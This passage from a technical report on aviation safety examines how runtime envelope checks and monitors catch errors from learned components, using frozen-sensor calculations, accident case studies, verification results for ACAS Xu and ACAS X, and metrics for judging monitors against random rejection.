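Kaakai and colleagues suggest handling inliers in operation with dissimilar or independent inputs that the system can compare with each other. They are more pessimistic about novelties, arguing that if a monitor could detect them at run time, the developers would already have included the relevant variable in the description of the domain. This assumes that the developers knew the variable mattered. In their own example the missing variable is air temperature, which airliners measure anyway, so the developers could have monitored it if they had thought of it. When nobody has thought of a variable, one remaining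 chance of detecting the problem is that the component's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, protection depends on a thorough search for relevant variables during development.

An envelope check cannot detect wrong labels, because developers build all three kinds of check from the inputs alone. They could replace every stall margin in the training data with a random number, and the bounds, the hull and the distances would stay the same. If the labels in the test data share the error, the network still scores well on the test.

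Faults that occur after the check are easy to overlook because they include ordinary programming mistakes. For example, the software may check the airspeed in metres per second and then convert it to the network's internal scale with the wrong constant, so the network receives a different value from the one the check accepted.

### A vane that freezes at 4.3°

In level flight at 100 m/s, the reference angle is 4.32°. Suppose the vane freezes there and the aircraft then slows down while staying level. The true angle rises with the inverse square of the airspeed, while the reading stays at 4.32°.

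The per-input bounds on the angle never trip, because 4.32° is between 1.8° and 15.6°. The airspeed bound trips below 60 m/s, but it would trip with a working vane too. By then the true angle is 12°, so even a perfect stall-margin function would overstate the margin by 7.7°.

The ratio bound trips when the frozen reading falls below 0.8 times the reference angle:

4.32° < 0.8 × 4.32° × (100/*V*)², or *V* < 100 × √0.8 ≈ 89 m/s

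At that speed the true angle is 5.4°, so the vane reads 1.1° low. A convex hull check trips at the same point, because the hull follows the lower edge of the data band. A distance check also accepts a margin around the band, so it trips later.

| Check | Airspeed at the alarm | True angle | Error of the vane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound or convex hull | 89 m/s | 5.4° | 1.1° |
| Distance, scaled radius 0.05 | 82 m/s | 6.4° | 2.1° |
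| Distance, scaled radius 0.1 | 75 m/s | 7.7° | 3.4° |

If the aircraft loses 0.5 m/s every second, the ratio bound trips 21 seconds after the vane freezes, and the distance check with the larger radius trips after 50 seconds. If the aircraft stays at 100 m/s, no check of the current reading trips, however long the vane has been frozen. The frozen reading is harmless at first because it is still correct, but nobody knows that the sensor has failed.

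When the aircraft accelerates instead, the frozen vane reads too high. The ratio bound trips at 114 m/s, with an error of 1.0°. The hull does not trip until 131 m/s, with an error of 1.8°, because it cuts across the inward-curving upper edge of the band. These errors make the function understate the margin, which is safer than overstating it.

Wider training data delay the alarm. If the smallest angles in the data are *f* times the reference angle and the vane freezes at angle α₀ and speed *V*₀, the ratio bound trips at speed *V*₀√*f*, when the error is α₀(1/*f* − 1).

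| Smallest angle in the data, relative to the reference | Airspeed at the alarm | Error of the vane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 89 m/s | 1.1° |
| 0.6 | 77 m/s | 2.9° |
| 0.5 | 71 m/s | 4.3° |

Developers might extend the training data to a load factor of 0.6 by adding flights in which the pilot gently pushes the nose down, so that the wings carry only 60 percent of the weight. The data then cover more manoeuvres, and the check raises fewer false alarms. But a reading of 4.3° at 80 m/s now falls inside the envelope, so the check no longer flags it when a frozen vane produces it. A check may catch sensor faults early only because its training data are narrow.

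If the software divides the ratio by the load factor from an accelerometer, and variations in weight change the result by at most 10 percent either way, the lower limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the alarm comes at 95 m/s, with an error of 0.5°. A second vane with a disagreement limit of 1° gives an alarm at 90 m/s, which is hardly better than the ratio bound, but its limit stays at 1° however widely the training flights vary. A test for a signal that has stopped moving could trip within seconds at any airspeed, although it would need a threshold low enough for smooth air.

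### Four accidents as a thought experiment

None of the following four accidents involved a learned component, but each involved false readings. What an envelope check would have done if a learned function had received those readings depends on assumptions about the function and its data.

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reports that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a reading of −8 ft during the approach, while the right one was correct. A height of −8 ft is impossible, but the reading was within the altimeter's design range, and the system marked it as usable.

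The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter. Because the altimeter reading was below 27 ft and the flaps were extended, the autothrottle switched to its landing mode and reduced thrust to idle while the aircraft was at about 2,000 ft. The aircraft was above its descent path and had to lose height, so the problem was not immediately apparent from its airspeed. The airspeed fell from 168 to 158 knots, rose to 169 and then fell again. The stall warning came almost a minute and a half after the thrust reduction, at 460 ft and 107 knots.

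If a learned landing function had used the same height, the first −8 ft sample would have violated per-input bounds set from clean data, because no correct record contains that value. The alarm could have come roughly nine minutes before the thrust reduction, when the captain's display already showed −8 ft during a landing-gear warning at about 8,300 ft.

The check would have needed clean training data. The Dutch Safety Board found 148 erroneous radio heights in recordings of 1,143 flights by this aircraft over ten months. Pilots had reported only a few of them. If developers had trained on such recordings without removing the errors, the lower bound for radio height could have been −8 ft or less. A joint check on radio height and pressure altitude might have failed too, because the same bad records would have shown a radio height of −8 ft at a pressure altitude of 2,000 ft. Comparing the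 two altimeters would have exposed these records during cleaning and the fault in flight.

A false reading of 5 ft would have been harder to catch. Every landing passes through 5 ft, so per-input bounds would accept it at any altitude. A joint check with pressure altitude would reject it at 2,000 ft, provided the function had access to the terrain height.

In the crash of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board, the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Boeing 737 MAX read about 21° higher than the right one. A flight-control function that relied on the left sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. An envelope check based on the illustrative stall-margin data would detect this bias. The smallest true angle in the data is 1.8°, so the reading would be at least 22.8° and would exceed the 15.6° bound as soon as the function started working.

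Stall tests could weaken that bound. If the training data included angles of up to 25°, the check would accept the reading whenever the true angle was below 4°, which in the example happens in level flight above about 104 m/s. A joint check would still trip, because such large angles do not occur at those speeds. But an alarm would help only if the fallback did not use the same sensor. A conventional formula given the left sensor's angle would also indicate an imminent stall.

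The Australian report on false readings marked as valid covers the Qantas flight 72 accident. On 7 October 2008, one of the three air-data units on an Airbus A330 in cruise produced brief spikes, including angles of attack of about 50° when the true angle was about 2°. The flight computers twice pitched the aircraft down, injuring more than 100 people. An envelope check with per-input bounds would have flagged the first sample of each spike.

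The flight computers detected a spike and used the memorised angle for 1.2 seconds. The design failed when a second spike was present at the end of that period, because the computers then accepted the new value. An envelope check that holds the last accepted input could fail in the same way if it stopped testing during the hold. A persistence counter could also filter out each spike as a momentary violation, and safety would then depend on which value the learned function used while the counter was running.

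The accident near Perpignan on 27 November 2008 comes closest to the frozen-vane calculation. An Airbus A320 was on a check flight at the end of a lease, with two pilots and five passengers on board, according to *Information Sheet I*, the first notice from the French investigators, the BEA. All seven died. Three days earlier, a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. FlightGlobal reported that water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze at cruise altitude. Unaware of this, the crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test its low-speed protection, and it stalled.

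The two vanes froze at ordinary cruise angles, 4.2° and 3.7° according to a Flight Safety Foundation summary. The aviation writer James Albright, who also works from the official report, gives 4.2° and 3.8° and places the freezing between 15:04 and 15:06, at about 32,000 ft. The aircraft crashed at 15:46. No check of the current readings could have tripped at 15:06, because the readings were still correct.

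Per-input bounds would never have tripped on these angles. With data like those in the example, a joint check would have tripped once the airspeed was about 11 percent below the speed at which the frozen angle was correct for level flight, which is before the stall, because a stall requires a much larger angle. For a real aircraft, the check would also need the flap position, because extended flaps provide more lift at the same angle. If the developers left out the flap position and mixed flights with flaps extended and retracted, the band would be wider and the alarm would come later.

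The two frozen vanes differed by no more than 0.5°, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. A vote among all three would have favoured the frozen pair over a working third vane. An alarm triggered when any vane disagreed would have worked once the true angle had moved far enough, but it would have shown only that at least one vane was wrong, not which.

### Collisions inside the ACAS Xu input ranges

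The model itself can be wrong even when the sensors work. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for collisions caused by the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Earlier proofs mostly covered single outputs, such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead. Bak and Tran studied the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and so changes the network's next input.

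The assumptions favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft follows each advisory instantly. A collision means the two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran searched backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collision states into about 1.27 million cells. For each cell, their software calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the states in which a network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeated this step until no states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the range of the networks. The software rounded the states to a grid to make the search finite, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision with the original networks to confirm it. They usually found and confirmed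 a collision in less than a minute.

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path, and the network turns it back |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The network keeps commanding right turns until the aircraft come within 500 ft |
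| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

All these speeds are within the networks' training ranges, and the angle ranges cover the full circle. An envelope check would raise an alarm at the start of each encounter, while the intruder is out of range, and then clear it. In the encounter where the network causes the collision, every input is inside the envelope for the last 60 seconds. A hull or distance check would do no better than a bounds check, because the lookup table supplies training examples throughout the ranges.

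In the last case, a tiny movement in the air changes the intruder's bearing from −180° to 180°, a jump across the entire input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Developers could remove the jump by giving the network the sine and cosine of the bearing. A check on the current input cannot detect it, because both −180° and 180° are valid bearings.

These collisions are rare among randomly chosen encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations with starting conditions spread evenly over the operating ranges. They found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they were closing vertically. These are not collision rates for real traffic, where the mix of speeds is different and intruders turn. Simulation can miss errors this rare. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no collision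 involved an intruder slower than 927 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 390 ft/s.

Some of the collisions may also stem from flaws in the lookup table. Bak and Tran did not test whether the table would have avoided them, and a slow aircraft may have few options against an intruder eight times as fast. For the first case, they suggest a longer detection range, which would require new training data. The second case is harder to excuse, because the aircraft would have been safe if the system had done nothing.

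Developers could narrow the envelope to conditions in which the system is safe. Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs avoids all collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. Two bounds on speed could enforce this range. However, 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the restriction would exclude most unmanned aircraft.

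Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the smaller HCAS and VCAS networks are safe under bounded aircraft dynamics, but relaxing those bounds led to potentially unsafe encounters. The HCAS proof also used fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder. Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks is also safe at those speeds. The results therefore agree, and the collisions appear only when the speeds vary across the full training ranges.

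### Unsafe regions in the vertical networks

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) examined vertical collision-avoidance networks, again with ideal assumptions. They used rules that specify which advisories are safe in each situation, which Platzer and other colleagues had already proved correct. Their new software searched for every input region in which a network could break these rules. If it finds none, the advisories covered by the analysis cannot lead to a collision from a state in which the rules still offer a safe choice, however long the encounter lasts.

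The analysis covers intruders in level flight, relative heights of up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds of up to 100 ft/s and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the closest approach. There is one network for each previous advisory. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict", so the results cover eight networks and only the advisories that call for pilot action.

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions found |
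|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

In one example, the network issues an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, then one to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. The aircraft collide six seconds later, although a different advisory would have prevented the collision.

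The number of regions is a poor measure of the risk, because they vary in size and the count depends on how the network divides its input space. The result does show that the errors are widespread within the training ranges. Even the two safe networks were no longer safe when Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, although they did not search those cases exhaustively.

They found the same pattern in a network they had trained to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but they proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space. The failures required unlikely gusts, so ordinary testing had not revealed them.

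### Errors in the table that the network learns from

A network can also reproduce its training data perfectly and still be unsafe if the data contain bad answers. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the system's developers to test a development version of the ACAS X table for airliners. At each of the 648,591,384,375 grid points, they compared the table's advisory with the advisories they had proved safe for aircraft on straight courses.

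With a pilot who takes three seconds to react, the table's advisory was safe or had no safe alternative at 97.7 percent of the points. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, a safer advisory was available than the one in the table.

In a second comparison, with a pilot who reacts immediately, the share was 2.4 percent. In one case from that comparison, the intruder is 4,000 ft away horizontally and 1,200 ft above the aircraft. The aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, the intruder is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal distance between them shrinks by 180 ft every second. If both continue, their altitudes cross after 12 seconds, when they are still about 1,800 ft apart horizontally. When they meet horizontally, after about 22 seconds, the aircraft is roughly 1,000 ft above the intruder. The table's advisory is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and the intruder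 descends to almost the same altitude just as the two meet horizontally.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues) gives typical ranges of up to 7 nautical miles for the distance, 4,000 ft for the height difference and 5,000 ft/min for the vertical speeds. The encounter is well inside all these ranges.

A network trained to reproduce this table would learn the mistaken advisory, and more accurate training would make it repeat the mistake more reliably. If the grid points served as training data, the input would be a training point, so its nearest-neighbour distance would be zero and even the strictest distance check would accept it. The safety nets described earlier would not help either, because they correct a network only where it disagrees with the table.

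The 2.3 percent is a share of grid points, not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. The grid is finer in dangerous situations, and the analysis counts every point equally, however rarely aircraft encounter it. The analysis also assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X often corrects its advisory a few seconds later. It leaves out the system's in-flight adjustments for the ground and for coordination with other aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may be too strict and produce false alarms. Some of the errors were real, though. The developers traced the "do not climb" case to a poor estimate of the horizontal timing and began improving that part of the system.

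One remedy Jeannin and colleagues propose is to compare the final advisory with the proven safe regions during flight and replace it if it does not comply. Unlike an envelope check, this tests the output, using the safe regions as a separate reference for what is correct. It could catch a bad advisory whether the cause was the table, the network or a flipped bit in between. It would still depend on the sensors, because a false height or speed could make a dangerous advisory look safe.

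## Measuring how much error the check removes

No input check can catch an error on an ordinary input, so the benefit of an envelope check depends on how many of the component's errors occur outside the envelope. Developers have to measure that number because they can't work it out from the envelope's shape or from a proof about the code.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that Dario and colleagues later simplified for single images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three to a monitor for cars. In the simplified form, each is a share of all test inputs:

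| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Residual hazard (RH) | Safety gain (SG) |
| Output is correct | No effect | Availability cost (AC) |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to *e*, the component's error rate without the check. Suppose a component gives 100 wrong outputs on 1,000 test inputs, and the check rejects 30 of the wrong outputs and 50 of the correct ones. The safety gain is 3 percent, the residual hazard 7 percent and the availability cost 5 percent. The detection rate is SG/*e*, or 30 percent, and the false-alarm rate is AC/(1 − *e*), or 5.6 percent.

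For a function that returns a number, developers first have to define "wrong". For example, the stall-margin function's output could count as wrong when it overstates the margin by more than 0.5°, with a looser limit for understating it.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes undetected errors as a share of all inputs, which is the residual hazard, from the error rate among accepted inputs. The second figure is RH/(1 − SG − AC), or 7.6 percent in the example, and it matters to a pilot deciding how far to trust an output. The two can differ widely. A check that rejected half of all inputs at random would halve the residual hazard but leave the error rate among accepted inputs unchanged.

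### Being outside the data and being wrong

Much of the research on such checks uses a different score. Researchers mix test data from the same source as the training data with data from elsewhere and measure how well the check separates the two, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this task is only a stand-in for rejecting wrong outputs, which is what a safety monitor should do.

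One study measured how many of an image classifier's errors a perfect detector would catch, meaning one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. The researchers could simulate this detector because they knew where each image came from. They paired three image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar data each and used two network designs, giving 54 cases. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar images showed objects for which the network had no category, so it misclassified all of them. Even in these cases, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many that the network classified correctly.

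These tests contain far more unfamiliar data than most flights would. One of the networks misclassifies 6.3 percent of ordinary test images. If half of all images were novel, a perfect detector would catch 94 percent of the errors. If one in a hundred were novel, the same detector would catch 14 percent of the same network's errors.

It can also be unclear which images count as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. A check that rejects every image from the first step onwards correctly detects the change in brightness, but four out of five of its alarms at that step are false because the network still gets those images right.

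The choice of score also affects which monitor looks best. Among six monitors, one that draws boxes around internal network values caught the most errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues raised the average share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 percent by leaving out training images that the network got wrong, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were justified. Developers of an envelope check could likewise leave out training points on which the component performs badly.

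Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, measure both abilities together. Their system accepts an output only if one score marks the input as familiar and a second marks the answer as reliable. They rate it by F1, which here combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that get a correct, accepted answer. For a network trained on 100 kinds of object, the reliability score alone gave an F1 of 57.0 out of 100 when the test included images very different from the training images, and adding the best familiarity score raised this to 59.2. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training images, the best improvement was from 67.4 to 67.7. An aircraft's inputs usually move away from the training data gradually, which is more like the second case.

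Monitors built on a network's internal values have the opposite weakness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the distance between internal values separated dogs from the familiar images with a score of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

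### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues measured all three quantities for their runway detector. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which it had seen in training or validation. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that overlapped the correct one by less than 70 percent. The drone tests used the same overlap measure but required only 50 percent.

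They compared three monitors:

- The flight-condition check tests whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the six ranges of the approach cone. These ranges come from the specification, but after the audit of the training images, the training data lay within them too.
- The image-property check tests brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount against quantile limits from the training images.
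- The internal-value check groups the values near the network's output that accompanied correct detections in training, and draws a box around each group. It raises an alarm when a new detection falls outside all the boxes.

Without a monitor, 20.2 percent of the images gave errors. The table gives every figure as a percentage of all images. The last column is this report's calculation from Dario and colleagues' figures, and multiplies each monitor's total rejection rate by 20.2 percent.

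| Monitor | Errors removed (SG) | Errors left (RH) | Correct outputs rejected (AC) | Errors removed by rejecting as many images at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight condition | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Flight condition and image properties | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| Flight condition and internal values | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 5.6 |
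| Image properties and internal values | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 5.5 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Other fields often use random rejection, which leaves the error rate among accepted outputs unchanged, as a reference point. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, rates scores on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (equivalent to random rejection). A check beats random rejection exactly when its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate.

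The flight-condition check rejected about 453 images, or 20.5 percent, and removed 4.6 points of error. Rejecting that many at random would have removed about 4.1 points. The rejected images included 102 errors. A random selection of the same size would include 92 on average, typically varying by about eight either way, so the difference could easily be luck. The same is true of the image-property check, which caught 91 errors against an expected 85. The internal-value check caught about 88 errors against an expected 47, which is far outside the random variation.

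With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls by almost half, from 20.2 to 10.5 percent. But the system answers on only 59 percent of the images, and 17.7 percent of those answers are wrong, so most of the apparent improvement comes from answering less often.

When the monitors are combined, their separate gains nearly add up. Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other, but the evidence is weak. Two random filters with the same rejection rates as the first two monitors would also catch mostly different errors, and together they would remove 7.2 points, compared with the 7.4 that Dario and colleagues measured.

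The flight-condition check is still needed despite its poor result. An aircraft outside the specified cone is not supposed to use the detector, so the system has to reject those images whether or not the network is right. The result does show that this network does not start to fail at the edge of the cone. The false alarms from the image-property check are harder to justify. Dario and colleagues give 1 percent as an example of a quantile limit. Even with 1 percent cut off at each end, four properties would reject at most 8 percent of images like those in training, but the check rejected 19.1 percent. The likely reason is that the test images showed new places, and training images from 22 runways were too few to cover that variety.

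### Noise, fog and blur

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths. The recorded flight conditions stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. Some of the results for the image-property check, again in percent of all images, are:

| Images | Wrong outputs | Images rejected | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
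|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 40.0 | 8.9 | 31.1 |
| Moderate frosted blur | 38.6 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 13.4 |
| Heavy frosted blur | 40.7 | 71.7 | 28.4 | 43.3 |
| Moderate defocus blur | 42.1 | 100 | 42.1 | 57.9 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 100 | 81.6 | 18.4 |

Under heavy noise, the check caught every error because it rejected every image, which was sensible because four out of five outputs were wrong. The check also rejected every image under moderate defocus blur, although the network was still right on 58 percent of them.

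Moderate frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the network's errors. The check rejected 19.4 percent of these images, almost the same share as without any blur. Random rejection at that rate would have removed 7.5 points of error, more than the 6.0 that the check removed. Light fog, by contrast, added only 4 points of error but doubled the rejections. The check responds to how much a corruption changes the four properties, which is a poor guide to how much the corruption increases the network's errors.

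The internal-value check, the best of the three on uncorrupted images, was the worst under heavy noise. It rejected 13.2 percent of the images and removed only 4.7 of the 81.6 points of error, while rejecting the same share of images at random would have removed 10.8. One likely reason is that the check tests the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to test when noise makes the network miss the runway.

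Comparing a check with random rejection is uninformative when the check rejects every image in a group, because randomly rejecting 100 percent of them would also remove every error. The check's advantage over random rejection appears only when corrupted and ordinary images are mixed. If 10 percent of images had heavy noise and the rest were uncorrupted, the image-property check would remove 11.9 points of error, compared with 7.2 for random rejection. If 1 percent had heavy noise, it would remove 4.9 points, compared with 4.1. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice, but that rarity also limits how much error the check can remove.

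### Limits of the runway experiment

The study covers one small network, trained and tested on synthetic images. Dario and colleagues left out the real landing footage in the collection because the network had not been trained for it. The positions and attitudes came from the image generator, so they were exact, but an aircraft would have to measure them. An error rate of 20 percent is far too high for a landing system, and a better network might fail in different places.

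The image-property check used separate limits for each property, so the results do not show whether a convex hull or distance check on the same properties would have done better. Dario and colleagues chose this simple version to illustrate the principle. They conclude that the monitored system's availability is too low for safety-critical use.

The 2,212 images are not independent either. There are 28 per runway on average, and if the network does badly on one runway, it will get many of that runway's images wrong. The random variation is therefore larger than the calculation above assumes, which makes the advantage of the first two checks even less certain. Since the code is public, other researchers could estimate the variation by repeatedly drawing 79 runways at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the three measures for each draw.

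The error rate of 20.2 percent is also unexplained. Each image contains exactly one runway, and the network's reported recall of 0.781 means that it missed the runway in 21.9 percent of images, so at least that many should count as wrong. With an error rate of 21.9 percent, rejecting images at random at the same rate as the flight-condition check would remove 4.5 percentage points of error, almost exactly what the check removed.

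### A test procedure

The evaluation should split the data by flight or site, so that the test flights play no part in training the component, drawing the envelope or setting the alarm threshold. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet did this in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022). For a drone that looks for a place to land, they took the test images from different video sequences than the training images. The injected faults should also differ from any the developers used to tune the check. Li, Sha and colleagues set their two thresholds with one kind of unfamiliar image and tested them with another. The F1 score was 26.0, while the best thresholds for the test images would have given 31.9.

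The developers take recorded flights and add one fault at a time from each class of in-envelope fault, such as a biased or frozen sensor. They also simulate departures from the envelope. They then run the component and the check on every flight twice, once with the fault and once without. If a fault makes every output wrong, random rejection removes errors as fast as any check does, so the developers need the fault-free run to see whether the fault changes the rejection rate. For moderate frosted blur, the rejection rate was 19.4 percent with the fault and 19.1 percent without it.

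**Results should be reported separately for each class.** Suppose the vane in the stall-margin example reads 1° low, and the true angles are spread evenly over the range in the training data. The bound on α/α_ref accepts every healthy reading from that range. With the fault, it rejects about 48 percent of readings at 100 m/s but only 17 percent at 60 m/s. An average of 32 percent would hide that the check is weakest where the aircraft is closest to stalling. Per-input bounds reject none of the faulty readings at either speed.

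A combined figure is meaningful only if the developers state how often they expect each fault and flight condition. In the drone tests by Torens and colleagues, the improvement in recall inside the limits depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside them. They also do not report how many correct outputs the monitor would have rejected, so the resulting loss of availability is unknown.

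The developers can compare the check with random rejection without running a new experiment. They multiply the total rejection rate by the error rate without the check, which gives the error reduction expected from rejecting the same share of outputs at random, and compare this with the safety gain. They should also report the error rate among accepted outputs, which shows whether the check works mainly by rejecting many outputs.

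An evaluation should state its sample sizes, including the number of independent flights or sites. That number matters more than the number of samples, because injecting a fault at many moments of the same flight adds samples but little evidence. If a check detects a frozen vane on all of 20 test flights, the developers can be 95 percent confident only that it detects at least 86 percent of such cases. Showing a detection rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence takes 299 flights without a miss.

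**Testing the whole system with and without the check measures its effect on safety and task performance.** The simplified measures treat every error as equally dangerous and every rejection as safe. The original definitions by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues instead compare the complete system's safety and task performance with and without the monitor. They demonstrated the difference with a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian. Per image, the monitor removed 18.7 of 24.7 points of error at an availability cost of 6.5 percent. Over 53 complete drives, it prevented only half of the accidents, and the availability cost was 80 percent because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive.

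*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a similar simulation-based evaluation for an aircraft taxiing on the ground. For an envelope check, such a simulation has to include the persistence counter, the hysteresis and the fallback, because these determine the effect of a false alarm. The safety gain can be negative. In Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues' tests of the landing drone, this happened in cases where the monitor rejected a good landing site. If the drone finds no other site, it stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is, which may be over a road.
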